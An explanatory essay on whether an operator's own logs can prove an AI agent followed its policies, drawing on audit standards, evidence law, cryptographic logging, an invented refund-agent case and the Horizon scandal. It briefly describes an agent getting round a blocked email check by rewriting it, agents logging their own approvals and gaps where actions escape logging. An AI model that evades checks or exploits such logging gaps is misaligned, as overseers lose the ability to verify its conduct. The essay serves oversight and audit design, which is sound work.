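# Can an organisation's own records show that its AI system followed its policies?

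## What must be shown before anyone can say a policy was followed?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching databases, sending emails or issuing payments, and other software carries them out. The organisation that deploys an agent, its operator, normally sets rules for it, such as a spending limit or a list of decisions that a person must approve first. Later, a customer with a complaint, an auditor, a regulator or a court may ask whether the agent followed those rules. None of them watched the agent at work, so they depend on records, chiefly the log, which is a list of entries that software makes as events happen. The operator usually produces this log with its own software and keeps it on its own servers. Even when everyone at the operator is honest, there is still a question of whether such a log is good enough evidence to show an outsider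 that the agent followed its policy.

### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence "the system followed its policy last month" sounds like a single claim, but it has four parts:

1. The system took certain actions.
2. The record contains every one of those actions.
3. A particular version of the policy was in force at the moment of each action.
4. Each action conformed to that version.

The operator's settings do not establish what the system did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains that an agent's configuration shows which actions it could take, while only a record made during the run can show which ones it took. Even that record may leave out too much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that lists a database call but omits the query and the data returned. In another example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the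 agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only the final email, nobody can tell whether the agent complied from the start or found a way around the rule after being blocked.

Auditors have long separated the question of whether the recorded events happened from the question of whether every event was recorded. The international auditing standard that Zhao borrows from uses the terms "occurrence" for the first and "completeness" for the second. A checker can test occurrence by picking an entry and confirming that the event happened, but this test can't find events that were never recorded. Under some conditions, an omission leaves no trace in the record at all.

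Policies also change, sometimes in the middle of the period that a claim covers, so the checker needs the exact text in force at each moment. The wording can determine whether an action was a violation, as in a case that Zhao constructed for teaching, with invented records. A firm states that a person approves every external email. On 6 March, its agent emails a document to a press address after a confirmation in the agent's chat interface. The firm's written policy requires a grant, which is a permission issued by a separate authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent. The server's log holds no such grant. The email might be consistent with a loose reading of the firm's statement, but it violates the written policy if the server's log is complete.

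Zhao's remedy is to fix the terms before anyone opens a record. A claim counts as auditable when it specifies:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period it covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the checker must be able to obtain from named writers;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The scheme adapts a practice from professional assurance, where practitioners check whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept a job. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this check because it names no policy, period or record.

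Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if a single authenticated action broke the policy. It is supported only if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and the checker finds that each one conforms. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the checker names the record that would have settled it. In the email case, one message lacks any reference to a grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. The checker would be wrong to report a violation, because the grant may have existed and been lost with the log. Zhao has not tested the method on real records, so its value for now is that it sets out clear questions.

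### Rules that a machine can check

Some policies depend only on facts that need no interpretation, such as whether a payment exceeds $200 or whether an approval preceded an action. Nian and colleagues call such rules structural, meaning that a program can check them if the records contain the right entries. One of their examples forbids an agent from making any external network call after reading a certain class of data, unless a step in between sanitises the data.

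But the record must contain the right fields, and Nian and colleagues state this formally. Let *F* be the set of fields that a policy needs, such as the amount, the time and the approver. If one field in *F* is absent from every recorded step that could bear on the policy, then the policy's value on that record is ⊥, or undecidable, rather than "comply" or "violate". As they remark, this is not a deep result, but its consequences are large. A payment log with no approval field cannot settle any question about approval, however many payments it records.

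"Disclose nothing sensitive" is a different kind of rule, which Nian and colleagues call semantic. Someone has to decide what counts as sensitive, to whom, and given what the recipient already knew. Two careful reviewers could read the same complete transcript and disagree. A good log preserves the message for reviewers, but they still have to use their judgement, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules outside their framework as an open problem. An operator can replace a semantic rule with a structural one, for instance by requiring a person to review every outgoing message that draws on customer data. A program can then check whether the review took place, but not whether the reviewer understood the message or judged it well.

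### Writing, keeping and checking

The everyday phrase "the company's records" doesn't distinguish between three roles. The writer makes the entries, the keeper holds the record and controls who sees it, and the checker compares the record with the claim. The comparison counts as verification only if the result could go against the party making the claim.

The writer of a log need not be a person. ISO's standard *Information and documentation — Records management* (2016) allows software to count as an agent in record-keeping if it routinely performs that work. It also defines one kind of transfer as a change in custody, ownership or responsibility. A log can therefore pass to a new keeper while its writer stays the same, and taking over the log does not mean the new keeper observed the events it records.

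In Zhao's email case, three systems write records: the agent, the authorization server that issues grants, and a mail gateway that every external email must pass through. Agreement among these records is good evidence, but the firm's identity team exports the server's log and its IT department exports the gateway's. This separation is real for a manager who doubts the team running the agent, so Zhao treats records run by other teams as independent. The records give less assurance to a client or regulator who doubts the firm itself, because all three files come from the firm.

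Many deployments lack even that much separation. Zhao observes that, by default, only the agent's own log records each of its actions, and that agents often record their own approvals too. If the operator's staff then check the operator's statement against that log, the same organisation has written, kept and checked the record. This is convenient and usually involves no dishonesty.

### Integrity, completeness and authenticity

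A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was made. It is complete if it includes every event it should. It is authentic if it is what it purports to be, which includes coming from the writer it names. Archivists link authenticity to integrity. *Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records*, an article in the journal *Archivaria*, assesses authenticity by whether the purported author wrote the record and whether anyone has since changed its essential character.

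None of these properties shows that a record is true. In *Reliability and Authenticity*, Duranti uses a separate term, reliability, for a record's capacity to stand for the facts it is about. She argues that a record's reliability comes from its form and from the controls on how people made it, and that nothing done afterwards can add to it. She compares two memos from a manager to an employee. The manager signs the first and routes it through a records office, but emails the second straight to the employee with no controls. Both are originals, but a reader may safely act on the first and ought to verify the second. Adding an electronic seal or time stamp to the second memo would not remove the need to verify it, because the seal would only guarantee that the memo had not changed.

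Duranti's test for a useful record also covers who wrote it. She argues that readers need to know that a competent person made the record within a reasonable time of the event, and that this person had a duty to make it accurate or a direct interest in doing so. An operator whose compliance is in question may well have that duty, but it may also benefit from an inaccurate record.

Duranti calls a single document complete when it has all its required elements, such as a date and a signature. In auditing, and for an agent's log, "complete" means that no entries are missing from the whole set. A log can therefore omit a payment even if every entry in it is authentic, unaltered and complete in Duranti's sense.

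### Hashes and signatures

Two cryptographic tools come up in almost every proposal for trustworthy logs, and the first is the hash. A cryptographic hash function computes a short value of fixed length from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, always gives 256 bits, and IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* adds that changing one bit of the file produces a radically different result. According to the glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function* from NIST, the US standards agency, approved functions are designed so that nobody can feasibly find a file that yields a hash specified in advance, or two different files with the same hash. This is why people describe a hash as a file's fingerprint.

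Suppose an auditor receives the hash of a log on 1 April and the log itself in June. She computes the hash of the June file, and if it matches the April hash, she has the file that existed on 1 April. The comparison works because the log's keeper could not change the April hash after the auditor received it. If the keeper had supplied the file and its hash together, a match would show only that the hash was computed from that file, since the keeper could have edited the file and then computed a new hash.

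A digital signature also links data to an identity. In the procedure described in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signatory has a private key, which must stay secret, and a public key, which anyone may know. Software typically hashes the data and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check the signature. If it is valid, it is evidence that the holder of the private key signed exactly these data and that nobody has modified them since. The recipient can show this evidence to a third party, and the signatory cannot easily deny signing later. As NIST warns, this depends on the secrecy of the private key. A thief who copies the key can sign as its owner.

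It matters whose key signs an agent's log. An operator that signs its own log and hands out copies commits itself to that version, which is useful to anyone who holds a copy. But the operator can sign a different version the next day, and that signature will also pass verification. Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether an entry was true when it was written, or whether some events were never recorded.

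### An example: the refund agent

In this invented example, an online retailer lets an AI agent pay refunds. Version 3 of its refund policy allows the agent to pay up to $200 without human approval. Version 4 lowers the limit to $100 and takes effect at noon on 14 March. The agent pays four refunds that month.

| Refund | Date | Amount | Human approval | Entry in the agent's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
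| R1 | 3 March | $80 | None | Yes |
| R2 | 10 March | $150 | None | Yes |
| R3 | 15 March | $150 | None | Yes |
| R4 | 20 March | $400 | None | No |

At the end of the month, the retailer claims that every March refund followed the rule in force. The claim names the actions and the period, but Zhao's standard also requires the version numbers, the records that would settle the claim, and who wrote those records.

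Both versions of the policy are structural rules, so applying them takes no judgement. Anyone with the whole table and the true date of the change can see that the claim is false, because R3 exceeds the limit in version 4 and R4 exceeds the limits in both versions. An outside checker does not have the table. The retailer provides a log with three entries, all accurate, unaltered and made by the agent. The log has integrity and authenticity, but it is incomplete because it omits R4. The retailer may not have noticed, since the agent may have paid R4 by a route that its logging code did not cover. The retailer is also the checker's only source for the text of the policy and the time at which version 4 replaced version 3, and the checker needs both to judge R3. If the retailer gives the true time, the log shows that R3 broke the rule, which is enough to contradict the claim, though the checker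 still does not learn of R4. If the retailer dates the change to 1 April, by mistake or otherwise, all three entries appear to conform. The question is what the checker would need to obtain, and from whom, to establish which version applied to R3 and to discover that the agent paid R4.

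## Why does a check that depends on the keeper return only the keeper's account?

The checker in the refund example has a log with three entries. She could read it more closely or hire a better analyst, and she would still not learn about R4, because R4 isn't in it. The general argument runs as follows:

1. To test a claim about what a system did, an outsider has to compare the claim with evidence of what happened.
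2. All of that evidence comes from the keeper, and the outsider holds nothing else to compare it with.
3. The keeper could have supplied the same evidence if the claim were false, whether by mistake or on purpose.
4. Evidence that would look the same either way cannot show whether the claim is true.

Therefore, when such a check comes out in the keeper's favour, it shows only that the claim agrees with the keeper's account of events.

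The argument doesn't cover results that go against the keeper, as when the retailer's own log and dates show that R3 broke the rule.

Other writers on AI agents have made much the same argument. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) considers a company that asks whether a control system really stopped an agent's action. Without a record that others can verify, the company "receives an answer from the party being asked". *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the forum of the EU's Apply AI Alliance, applies the point to the logging duty in the EU's AI Act. It argues that more detail in a log doesn't help a reader who distrusts the operator, because the reader still can't test it. These writers have a stake in the conclusion. Oswal and Cadeddu work at Aurite AI, which is piloting a control system of this kind,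 and the post's author offers an open tool for checking agents' records. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence, and the argument has to be judged on its premises.

The weak premise is that the outsider has nothing else to compare the evidence with. Whether it is true depends on what she needs from the keeper.

### When the keeper only hands over the data

A checker who depends on the keeper for a file may still be able to test it. The auditor who received a hash in April can detect a change to the log she receives in June, as she could with an earlier copy of the log. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that an operator with access to both their database and its signing keys could rewrite the log and sign it again. A customer who had already exported the log could detect the change by comparing the two versions. The exported copy also came from the operator, but the operator can no longer alter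 it.

Feinberg reported in *The Independent* that Facebook had given misinformation researchers data covering only about half of its US users, and that a research group called Social Science One had used the data for two years before this emerged. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the gap by comparing the data with figures that Facebook had published. According to Engadget, those figures came from Facebook's "Widely Viewed Content Report", and Facebook blamed a technical error for the gap.

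So the argument fails here, but only for errors that make the two sources disagree. Giglietto's sources both came from Facebook, and he caught the error because they disagreed. If the same fault had affected both, they might have agreed and falsely reassured him. In the refund example, a hash from April protects the three entries that the retailer logged in March, but it does not reveal R4, whereas a bank statement from the customer who received the $400 would.

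### When the keeper runs or explains the check

Suppose the retailer refuses to release its log but offers to run the verification software itself and send the result. The checker receives a message that the log passed, but she could receive the same message if the software were broken or nobody had run it.

One of Oswal and Cadeddu's own verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The status signal relied on the absence of errors, and a disconnected program produces none. They conclude that customers must be able to run the verifier outside the vendor's systems. The Apply AI Alliance post adds that the verifier should share no code with the program that made the record, because a bug in shared code could affect both.

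Even a checker who has the log and her own software may need the keeper to explain what the entries mean. If only the retailer can tell her when version 4 took effect, the retailer's answer determines the verdict on R3, even though she does the arithmetic.

Some checks require the original AI model, for example to see how it would have decided a case on slightly different facts. The reviewer then depends on whoever hosts the model, and the host may have withdrawn it. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reports on 22 retired models from three providers, with a median of about 16 months between release and retirement. A reviewer can't assume that a newer model would decide as the original did. One replacement that a hosting company recommended reached a different decision from the old model in 19 of 50 test cases. That figure is only a rough guide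 to how often the two models would disagree, because Ku and Siddiqui paired up existing outputs and the models had run with different settings.

In all these cases, the argument holds as long as the outsider has to trust the keeper's result or explanation. It no longer applies if she runs the check herself against definitions that the keeper fixed in advance.

### When the keeper is the only writer

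Even if the checker gets the full copy of the log she asked for, taken the moment March ended, and her own software finds every signature valid, the retailer's software still wrote every entry. She has nothing that would reveal a payment it failed to record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) borrows its title from the courtroom to describe a record like this, backed only by its own writer.

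Stricter checks on the log itself don't help. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 defective versions of three invented decision records and ran an automated format check on them. The check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others, including one whose claim, rule and limits fields were empty. Brandes also defines more demanding checks, but a false record can pass all of them. He concludes that testing whether a record is faithful to events requires something outside the record.

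The Apply AI Alliance post proposes numbering the entries, so that a record holding entries 0 and 2 shows that 1 is missing. This reveals when someone has deleted a numbered entry, but it would not reveal that R4 is missing, because R4 bypassed the logging code and never received a number. The other three refunds are numbered 0, 1 and 2, so the sequence looks complete.

### One log, two histories

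Zhao turns the argument into a short proof. In the model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. The audited party writes its own records and may leave out actions, but it never records an action it did not take. There may also be an independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team. This writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge its records.

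Zhao calls a possible history of the period, including its records, a "world". A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if, in every world that fits the model, it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. The lemma is that if two worlds contain the same records but the claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both.

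The omitted refund shows why. To keep the date of version 4 out of the matter, take a simpler claim: the agent paid no refund above $200 in March without human approval. Two histories fit the retailer's log:

- The agent paid R1, R2 and R3, and the log lists all three. The claim is true.
- The agent also paid R4, which was $400 without approval, and the logging code missed it. The log lists R1, R2 and R3. The claim is false.

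The two logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, so the only correct verdict is "undecidable". The proof doesn't depend on the checker's skill, so a better auditor or a more capable AI model would face the same limit.

Soundness allows no errors, though, and a checker who can accept some risk may learn more from the log. Suppose that before she opens it, she puts the odds of an unapproved refund above $200 at 1 to 4. She also believes that the retailer's software fails to log such a refund one time in 100. A log that contains none then lowers the odds to 1 to 400. If she instead believes that the software misses half of them, the odds fall only to 1 to 8. She can't learn from the log which failure rate is right, so how much a clean log should reassure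 her depends on her other reasons to trust the retailer's logging. She has to get those from a test of the software or a comparison with another record, or else accept the retailer's assurance.

### What the outside evidence has to cover

Three corollaries follow from the lemma, and each rules out the verdict "supported" when a particular kind of evidence is missing.

The first result concerns coverage. The checker can never return "supported" if a violation could always have happened without changing any independent record she reads. The retailer's log on its own is therefore not enough. She needs a record of effects, such as the bank's list of payments or the log of a gateway that every refund must pass through.

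The second concerns authorisation. If the policy requires a person to approve each action and the details that determine its effect, such as the amount and the recipient, independent records must show that the person approved both. The agent could write "approved by a manager" beside a $400 refund even if no manager had approved anything. An entry in a separate approval system is also not enough if it omits the amount, since the manager might have approved $40.

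A record can be intact without being complete. Signatures, hash chains (in which each entry includes a hash of the one before) and checkpoints held by outsiders protect the entries that the audited party submits. If it never submits an action, those entries still verify. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives an example that involves no AI agent. A company that monitors 3,413 public addresses had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of what they returned. In 74 of those cases, the reading stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the company's instrument. A hash of such a reading is correct and can be signed and verified, but it covers only the beginning of the page.

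These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for support. A gateway's log, for example, is of limited use if the agent can send a payment without going through the gateway.

### Why refuting a claim takes less evidence

One violation contradicts a claim about every action, so the checker can refute the claim without knowing about the rest of the month. She needs one authenticated action and, if the violation is a missing approval, an approval log that is complete for the relevant period. Zhao proves that the verdict "contradicted" is then correct in every world that contains those records. To support the claim, she needs evidence that would have exposed a violation anywhere in the period.

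Zhao's email case shows the difference. Its claim is that in March the agent emailed no attachment outside the firm without a grant that someone had already approved. The case takes the claim through five states of the evidence:

| Evidence | Finding | Effect on the March claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's configuration, which lets it email any address and includes an approval step | The configuration records no emails | Undecidable |
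| Agent, authorization server and mail gateway agree on an email's recipient and attachment, and the server shows prior approval | This email complied | Still undecidable until the checker has matched every other email |
| The agent logged a confirmation in its chat interface, the gateway delivered the email, and the server's complete log holds no grant | This email broke the policy | Contradicted |
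| An email has no reference to a grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email | No support |
| The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email | No support |

In the last state, the gateway's record shows an email that is missing from the signed log and has no grant on the server. This suggests a violation, but someone at the firm may have sent the email from the same account. Zhao suggests that the gateway also record which program sent each message. Without that field, the gateway's record exposes the gap in the log but doesn't show who was responsible.

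An investigator looking for violations can learn a lot from the keeper's records, since one damaging entry may be enough to show one. A buyer or regulator who wants to know that no violations occurred needs much more evidence.

### When the model's assumptions fail

Zhao assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. If it can also invent them, the same records are consistent with more histories, so every case that was undecidable stays undecidable. It also becomes harder to show that the policy was broken. In the case of the email that broke the policy, only the agent's own entry ties the message to the agent, because the gateway shows just a shared account. A firm has little reason to fabricate a violation by its own agent, but an employee who sent the email personally might want the agent to be blamed.

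The assumption that the independent writer is accurate matters more. If the authorization server sometimes fails to record grants, a missing grant no longer proves a violation. If the gateway sometimes misses emails, a perfect match between its log and the agent's no longer proves that every email complied. A mismatch is still useful because two records that disagree about the same email can't both be right, so the checker knows which email to investigate.

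If a client doubts the whole firm, the model has no independent writer to rely on in the email case, because all three writers belong to the firm being audited.

### Does this accuse honest keepers?

A company's records don't prove that its AI system followed its policies if they could look the same when it hadn't. Ordinary faults are enough to cause this, even at a company with careful staff and good controls. The retailer did not hide R4, and Oswal and Cadeddu did not intend their verifier to sit idle. Dai and colleagues found that a widely used agent harness (the software that runs an agent) leaves some of the model's tool calls out of its records, with no sign of bad faith.

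An honest organisation may also hold records that some of its own staff have altered, and its management could hand them over in good faith. *Accountability Capture* (2025) reports a survey of 100 people who work with algorithmic systems. Of the 58 who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes positive. Yet 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and one described people making mass changes to records to fit their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit. This single anonymous account doesn't show how common the practice is.

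An honest keeper can benefit from an outside check, because its own records look the same as those of a keeper that left something out. But it doesn't always need one. Courts and auditors accept a business's own records under certain conditions. Oswal and Cadeddu also acknowledge that simpler controls inside the agent's own software are enough when the agent has only a few fixed actions, it deals with no outside parties, and nobody else will ever need convincing.

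### Who checks the second record?

The other objection is that a second record also has a keeper. If the retailer's log needs the bank's list of payments to confirm it, the bank's list seems to need a third record, and so on without end.

The second record is still useful despite this, because its purpose is to make a hidden violation depend on two failures instead of one, not to remove all need for trust. Suppose each record has a probability *p* of missing a given violation. If the failures are independent, both records miss it with probability *p*². At *p* = 1%, that is 1 in 10,000. If the failures have a correlation *ρ*, the probability is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). Ghanem and Al-Bander use this formula for faults that an AI system and an AI auditor both miss, and it also applies to two records. With *ρ* = 0.5, the chance that both miss the violation is about 1 in 200, which is only half the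 risk with a single record.

The value of the check therefore depends on whether the two records can fail together. If the retailer's agent log and its accounting system take their data from the same internal payment service, a refund that bypasses the service is missing from both. A third record fed by that service would add almost no evidence. The bank's record is better because the bank uses different software and has no obvious reason to conceal the retailer's refunds.

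The objection is right that the chain ends in an assumption. Ghanem and Al-Bander state their assumptions, including that nobody has compromised the outside witness and that the parties do not collude in ways their grades fail to capture. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) does the same for audits of AI developers, with four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the next, they assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At the third, they assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Even the highest level, which is infeasible today according to the paper, could miss a method of evasion that its designers hadn't thought of.

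Some of these assumptions are much easier to accept than others. If the checker has only the retailer's log, she has to assume that the retailer recorded every refund. If she also has the bank's list, she has to assume instead that the list covers every account the agent could pay from, and that the bank did not happen to lose, or help hide, the same $400 payment.

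## When do courts and auditors accept a keeper's own records?

Courts, tax offices and auditors routinely accept records that a business wrote and kept itself, and they would struggle to work otherwise. A hospital relies on its own chart to show which drug a nurse gave, and a lender relies on its own ledger to show what a borrower owes. If such records could never support a claim, creditors could not prove many genuine debts.

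A business has its own reasons to keep accurate records. A shop that loses track of its sales can't bill its customers or reorder stock. Customers also complain when a bill is too high. And clerks make most entries before anyone knows there will be a dispute, when they have little reason to slant them. Errors still happen, but these are reasons to think they are rare.

### The business-records exception

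To be admitted as evidence in an American court, a company's ledger must first satisfy the rule against hearsay. Hearsay is a statement someone made outside the trial, offered as proof of what it asserts. Courts normally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it about what they saw, how well they remember it or whether they are lying.

Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for business records. *§ 33.10 Business Records*, a chapter of a legal treatise, sets out the requirements, which in substance are:

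- someone made the record at or near the time of the event;
- the information came from a person with first-hand knowledge;
- the organisation kept the record in the course of a regular activity, and making such records was its regular practice;
- the record's custodian or another qualified witness shows all this, in testimony or in a written certificate;
- neither the source of the information nor the way the record was made suggests that it is untrustworthy.

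An outsider would use the last requirement to challenge a record. A committee report from the US Courts explains that a project to restyle the rules had uncovered an ambiguity in this exception and its neighbours. The amended wording, which Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence* reproduces, puts the burden on the opponent, because the record is admitted if "the opponent does not show" a lack of trustworthiness. An opponent who had no part in making the record must therefore find out what was wrong with how the other side made it.

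In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway offered as evidence a statement its engineer had given two days after a crossing accident. The engineer had died before the trial. The US Supreme Court upheld the statement's exclusion, reasoning that a railway's business is running trains, not preparing for lawsuits. *Accident Reports*, a Harvard Wiki teaching note, draws a broader lesson from the lower court's opinion: routine generally promotes accuracy, but a company that routinely writes accident reports may still have a powerful reason to misrepresent what happened.

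Rule 803(7) allows a party to use a missing entry as evidence that an event did not happen. The business must have regularly kept records of that kind of event, and the opponent can again try to show that the source is untrustworthy. In the refund example, the retailer could offer its March log as evidence that the agent paid no $400 refund. A court might well admit the log, even though the agent did pay R4. The judge or jury could still find the customer's bank statement more convincing.

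### Certificates for machine records

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the US federal courts, thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to the output of an AI process. The law's remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. A log written by an AI agent may therefore face fewer questions before it reaches a jury than a ledger written by a clerk.

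Two rules that took effect in 2017 let a certificate replace a live witness. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify that an electronic system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify that data copied from a device or file matches the original, usually by checking that both have the same hash. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to object, but the person who signs the certificate may work for the keeper.

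Neither certificate proves that the record is true. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules points out that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity, not reliability, so an opponent may still object that the certified output is wrong. A certificate under Rule 902(14) would show that the court's copy of the refund log matches the file on the retailer's server, but R4 would be missing from both.

The committee drafted Rule 707 to close a related gap. A party that presents an AI system's conclusion through an expert has to satisfy the reliability test for expert testimony, but a party that submits the output without an expert might avoid it. Rule 707 would apply the same test in both cases. The party offering the output would have to show that it is based on sufficient data and was produced by reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts.

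The proposal has made little progress. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting. Critics objected that it might cover evidence that courts already admit routinely, such as location data and surveillance footage, and that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule but did not send it forward, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it could not take effect for more than three years. At hearings on 15 October 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), panellists struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as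 "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Under the committee's note to the redraft, judges would consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access. The rule probably wouldn't apply to the refund log, because a list of payments is not an expert opinion, but it might apply to a report in which an AI model concludes that every March refund followed the policy.

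The rules make rather different assumptions:

| Rule | Routine | Motive | Chance to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 803(6), business records | Regular practice tends to produce accurate entries | A motive to misrepresent can keep the record out, if the opponent shows it | The opponent can attack the source and the way the business made the record |
| 803(7), missing entries | The business regularly records events of that kind | As for 803(6) | As for 803(6) |
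| 902(13), system output | The system produces accurate results | No separate test | The opponent gets notice and can still dispute reliability |
| 902(14), copied data | No assumption about how the original came to be | No separate test | The opponent can contest the copying and still dispute the contents |
| Redrafted 707, AI conclusions | Validation in similar conditions does the work of routine | Judges consider whether outsiders have evaluated the system | The opponent gets notice, and judges ask whether it has enough information about the system |

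The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. Under it, a party that calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item would only then have to prove that it is more likely than not authentic. This is a sensible way to stop baseless accusations, but it again requires the outsider to produce evidence before the keeper does.

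### How auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors have this difficulty in every job, since the client writes the accounts they check. They deal with it partly by ranking evidence by its source and how they obtained it. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator that oversees audits of public companies, treats evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company as more reliable than evidence from inside it. It also ranks evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents above copies. The international standard, ISA 500, contains a similar ranking, which the UK's audit regulator, the FRC, restates in its *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023).

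Auditors can use a client's own records, but AS 1105 requires them to test whether the information is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls for ensuring that it is. Questioning the company's staff is never enough on its own, and an auditor can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind.

When a company gives its auditor a bank statement, the information came from outside the company, but the company could have changed it before passing it on. Under AS 1105, the auditor should therefore learn how the company received and handled such electronic information, and then test either the information for modifications or the controls over it.

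It is safer for the auditor to ask the bank. Auditors call a third party's direct written reply to their question a confirmation. PCAOB's *AS 2310* requires the auditor to choose the items, send the request directly to the third party and receive the reply directly from it. If the client sent the requests, it could leave out inconvenient items, send others to a friend who would answer in the bank's name, or alter the replies. If a reply goes to the client by mistake, it doesn't count until the bank sends it again to the auditor.

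The same concern applies to any go-between, such as an online service that carries the requests. The auditor must consider whether the client could override the service's safeguards, for instance because the client owns the service. If the client could, the auditor should not use the service. The reasons for replacing the old American standard, published in the Federal Register (2023), included enforcement actions over failures such as losing control of confirmations.

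How the auditor words the question also matters. She could ask the retailer's bank to confirm refunds R1, R2 and R3, and the bank would truthfully say yes. She could instead send what AS 2310 calls a blank form, which leaves the bank to fill in the information, and ask for every payment from the account in March. The answer would include R4. However, blank forms take more effort to answer, and fewer people reply to them.

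Even direct access to the bank's data may not show that nothing is missing. The FRC warns that a software connection to a third party may give evidence that figures are accurate but not that they are complete.

Management can refuse to let the auditor write to a third party, perhaps because of a legal dispute with that party. *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, a guide from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, explains that the international standard, ISA 505, then requires the auditor to ask for the reasons, look for evidence that they are valid, reconsider the risk of fraud and try other procedures. If the refusal is unreasonable or the other procedures fail, she must tell those who oversee the company's management and consider the effect on her opinion. A client can therefore keep control of the evidence, but the audit report may be less favourable as a result.

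The standards are changing, though not in this respect so far. In August, IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international auditing standards, proposed a revised ISA 500 with stronger requirements for judging whether information is reliable. Comments are due by 15 December. In September, the board discussed its first full draft of a revised ISA 505.

Wirecard, a German payments company, is the standard example of why auditors should confirm balances directly with banks. Its accounts included about €1.9 billion that trustees supposedly held for it in Asian banks. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that the auditor, EY, had for several years not asked a Singapore bank directly about the balances, and had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard itself. By 2020 the money was supposedly in two banks in the Philippines, but both said Wirecard was not their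 client. EY declined to approve the 2019 accounts. Wirecard then admitted the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency that June.

### The Post Office and Horizon

English law once required a party relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. This requirement was in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 until Parliament repealed it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. Lawyers had worried that sound prosecutions might fail on a technicality. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted the repeal, the Law Commission recommended it in 1997, and it took effect in 2000.

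Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. This saves time in a dispute about a parking machine. A defendant can rebut the presumption, but whoever runs the computer usually holds the evidence of a fault.

Horizon was the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and ran for the Post Office. Subpostmasters, who were mostly self-employed people running local branches, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock they should have. If they had less, the Post Office usually demanded the difference. It also prosecuted many of them itself, so the alleged victim investigated the case and controlled what material the defence received. More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

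Fujitsu held the detailed audit data. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for extracts, known as ARQ data after the "audit record queries" that produced them. Their contract limited how many it could request without paying more. A subpostmaster saw only the reports available on Horizon in the branch. Fujitsu also kept a list of the system's known errors, which a defence lawyer could have used to decide where to look for faults. The Post Office resisted disclosing this list even in the later civil litigation.

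Lawyers for Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for information about Horizon's faults and argued that she could not have a fair trial without it. A jury convicted her in 2010 of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The law allowed her to rebut the presumption, but she couldn't get the information she needed to do so.

Horizon was tested properly only when more than 500 claimants sued as a group, with outside funding and their own computing expert. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. He judged the original version not remotely robust and its 2010 successor not reliable enough to justify the Post Office's confidence in it. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Some of the transactions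 they inserted would have looked like the subpostmaster's own, so even the record of who made an entry was open to doubt.

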